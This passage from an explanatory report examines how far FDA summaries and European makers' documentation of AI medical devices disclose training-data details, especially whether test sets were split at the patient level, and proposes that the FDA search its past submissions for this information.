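These percentages overstate how much the summaries disclose, because the team had already excluded 586 of the 1,105 summaries for lacking any relevant evidence. Another 128 of the remaining 519 also had none, so 714 summaries (65%) contained no evidence on any principle. The 519 summaries covered an average of about 1.5 of the six principles, which falls to 0.7 if the excluded summaries count as zero. The trend among the 519 would not show whether the share of excluded summaries changed over the years.

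#### The split was not among the items

The keywords that Salih and colleagues used include "bias", "robustness" and "repeatability", but not "training", "test set", "patient" or "leakage". A summary could state "No patient contributed data to both the training and test sets" without containing any of the keywords. The team did check by hand the summaries that had no keywords, and it linked the FDA principle on independent datasets to robustness. But a summary can also count as having evidence of robustness if it reports that the device gives the same answer twice, so the 57.6% with such evidence does not show how many companies described the split.

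The existing studies can't show whether the 2021 principle on independence has affected disclosure. If every company had begun to confirm a patient-level split in 2022, the scores from Lin and colleagues would not have changed, and those from Salih and colleagues might have risen slightly under robustness. Scores could also have risen while companies stopped describing their splits, if more summaries had given results by age and sex.

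Adding the item would be fairly easy now that a language model can read the whole collection. Researchers could record whether a summary describes the split, whether it states the level, and whether it confirms that no patient is in both sets. They would need to record a statement that the sets are "independent" separately from a statement about patients, since the FDA's specimen summary uses the first. They would also have to check a sample by hand, because if only 3% of summaries confirmed a patient-level split, most of the positives from a model with a 15% false alarm rate would be false.

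### What makers of European products publish

Most diagnostic software sold in Europe has no public summary, so researchers there have to rely on what the makers choose to publish. The products are also hard to find. Windecker and colleagues note that Europe has no dedicated public list of AI devices with a CE mark, the label a device needs for sale in the European Union, and that the EU's device database was not yet fully open to the public.

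*A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 certified products, and the results ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the available points. All 14 makers described what goes into the product and what comes out. Information about training data was much rarer:

- Five gave the locations where the data came from.
- Five gave the number of samples in each class, such as patients with and without the disease.
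- Three gave the period in which the data were collected.
- Two named the scanners or other equipment.

A hospital could use the locations and dates to check whether some of its own patients might be in the training data, but it would not have the locations for nine of the 14 products. The study's questions on how makers developed their algorithms do not cover the level at which the data were split.

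The four products without scientific publications scored lowest, which suggests that much of the available detail comes from journal articles. But van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64 of 100 radiology products with a CE mark. A follow-up on 173 products (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in radiology*) sorts papers by what they measure, from technical accuracy to effects on patients and costs. Under this system, a paper counts as evidence of accuracy whether it split its data by image or by patient, so more papers would not necessarily mean more reliable figures.

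*Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, a review of proposals, reports that some researchers have suggested the Medical Device Regulation should specify what makers must tell users, including the types of data used for training and validation. Another proposal is to publish more through the EU's device database. Neither change would reveal patient overlap unless the rules explicitly required makers to report it.

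### Why a silent summary proves little

All of these studies measure what the public can read, and regulators often have much more. American summaries average 11 pages, while the full submission often runs to hundreds, according to Li and colleagues. If a summary does not describe the data split, the FDA may or may not have received a complete account of it. Windecker and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Salih and colleagues all acknowledge that the FDA may hold information that the summaries omit.

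The same caution applies to evidence from trials. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) looked for registered trials and published outcome studies of every AI device on the FDA's list up to December 2025, and found that only three had been tested on patient outcomes. The researchers, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, say that missing public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep", but call the lack of transparency a separate and real problem.

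The FDA may have checked for patient overlap even if a device's summary doesn't mention it. That possibility is of little help to a hospital choosing a product, because the hospital can't tell which products were checked. But a critic who uses these omissions to argue that the FDA authorises devices with leaked test data is going beyond the evidence.

Only the FDA can find out how often the submissions themselves leave out the level at which data were split. It is already exploring language models for its own work, and could use one to search past submissions for this information, check a sample by hand and publish the totals without naming any company. If most submissions include it, adding a sentence to each summary would fix the problem; otherwise, the FDA would need to start asking companies for it.
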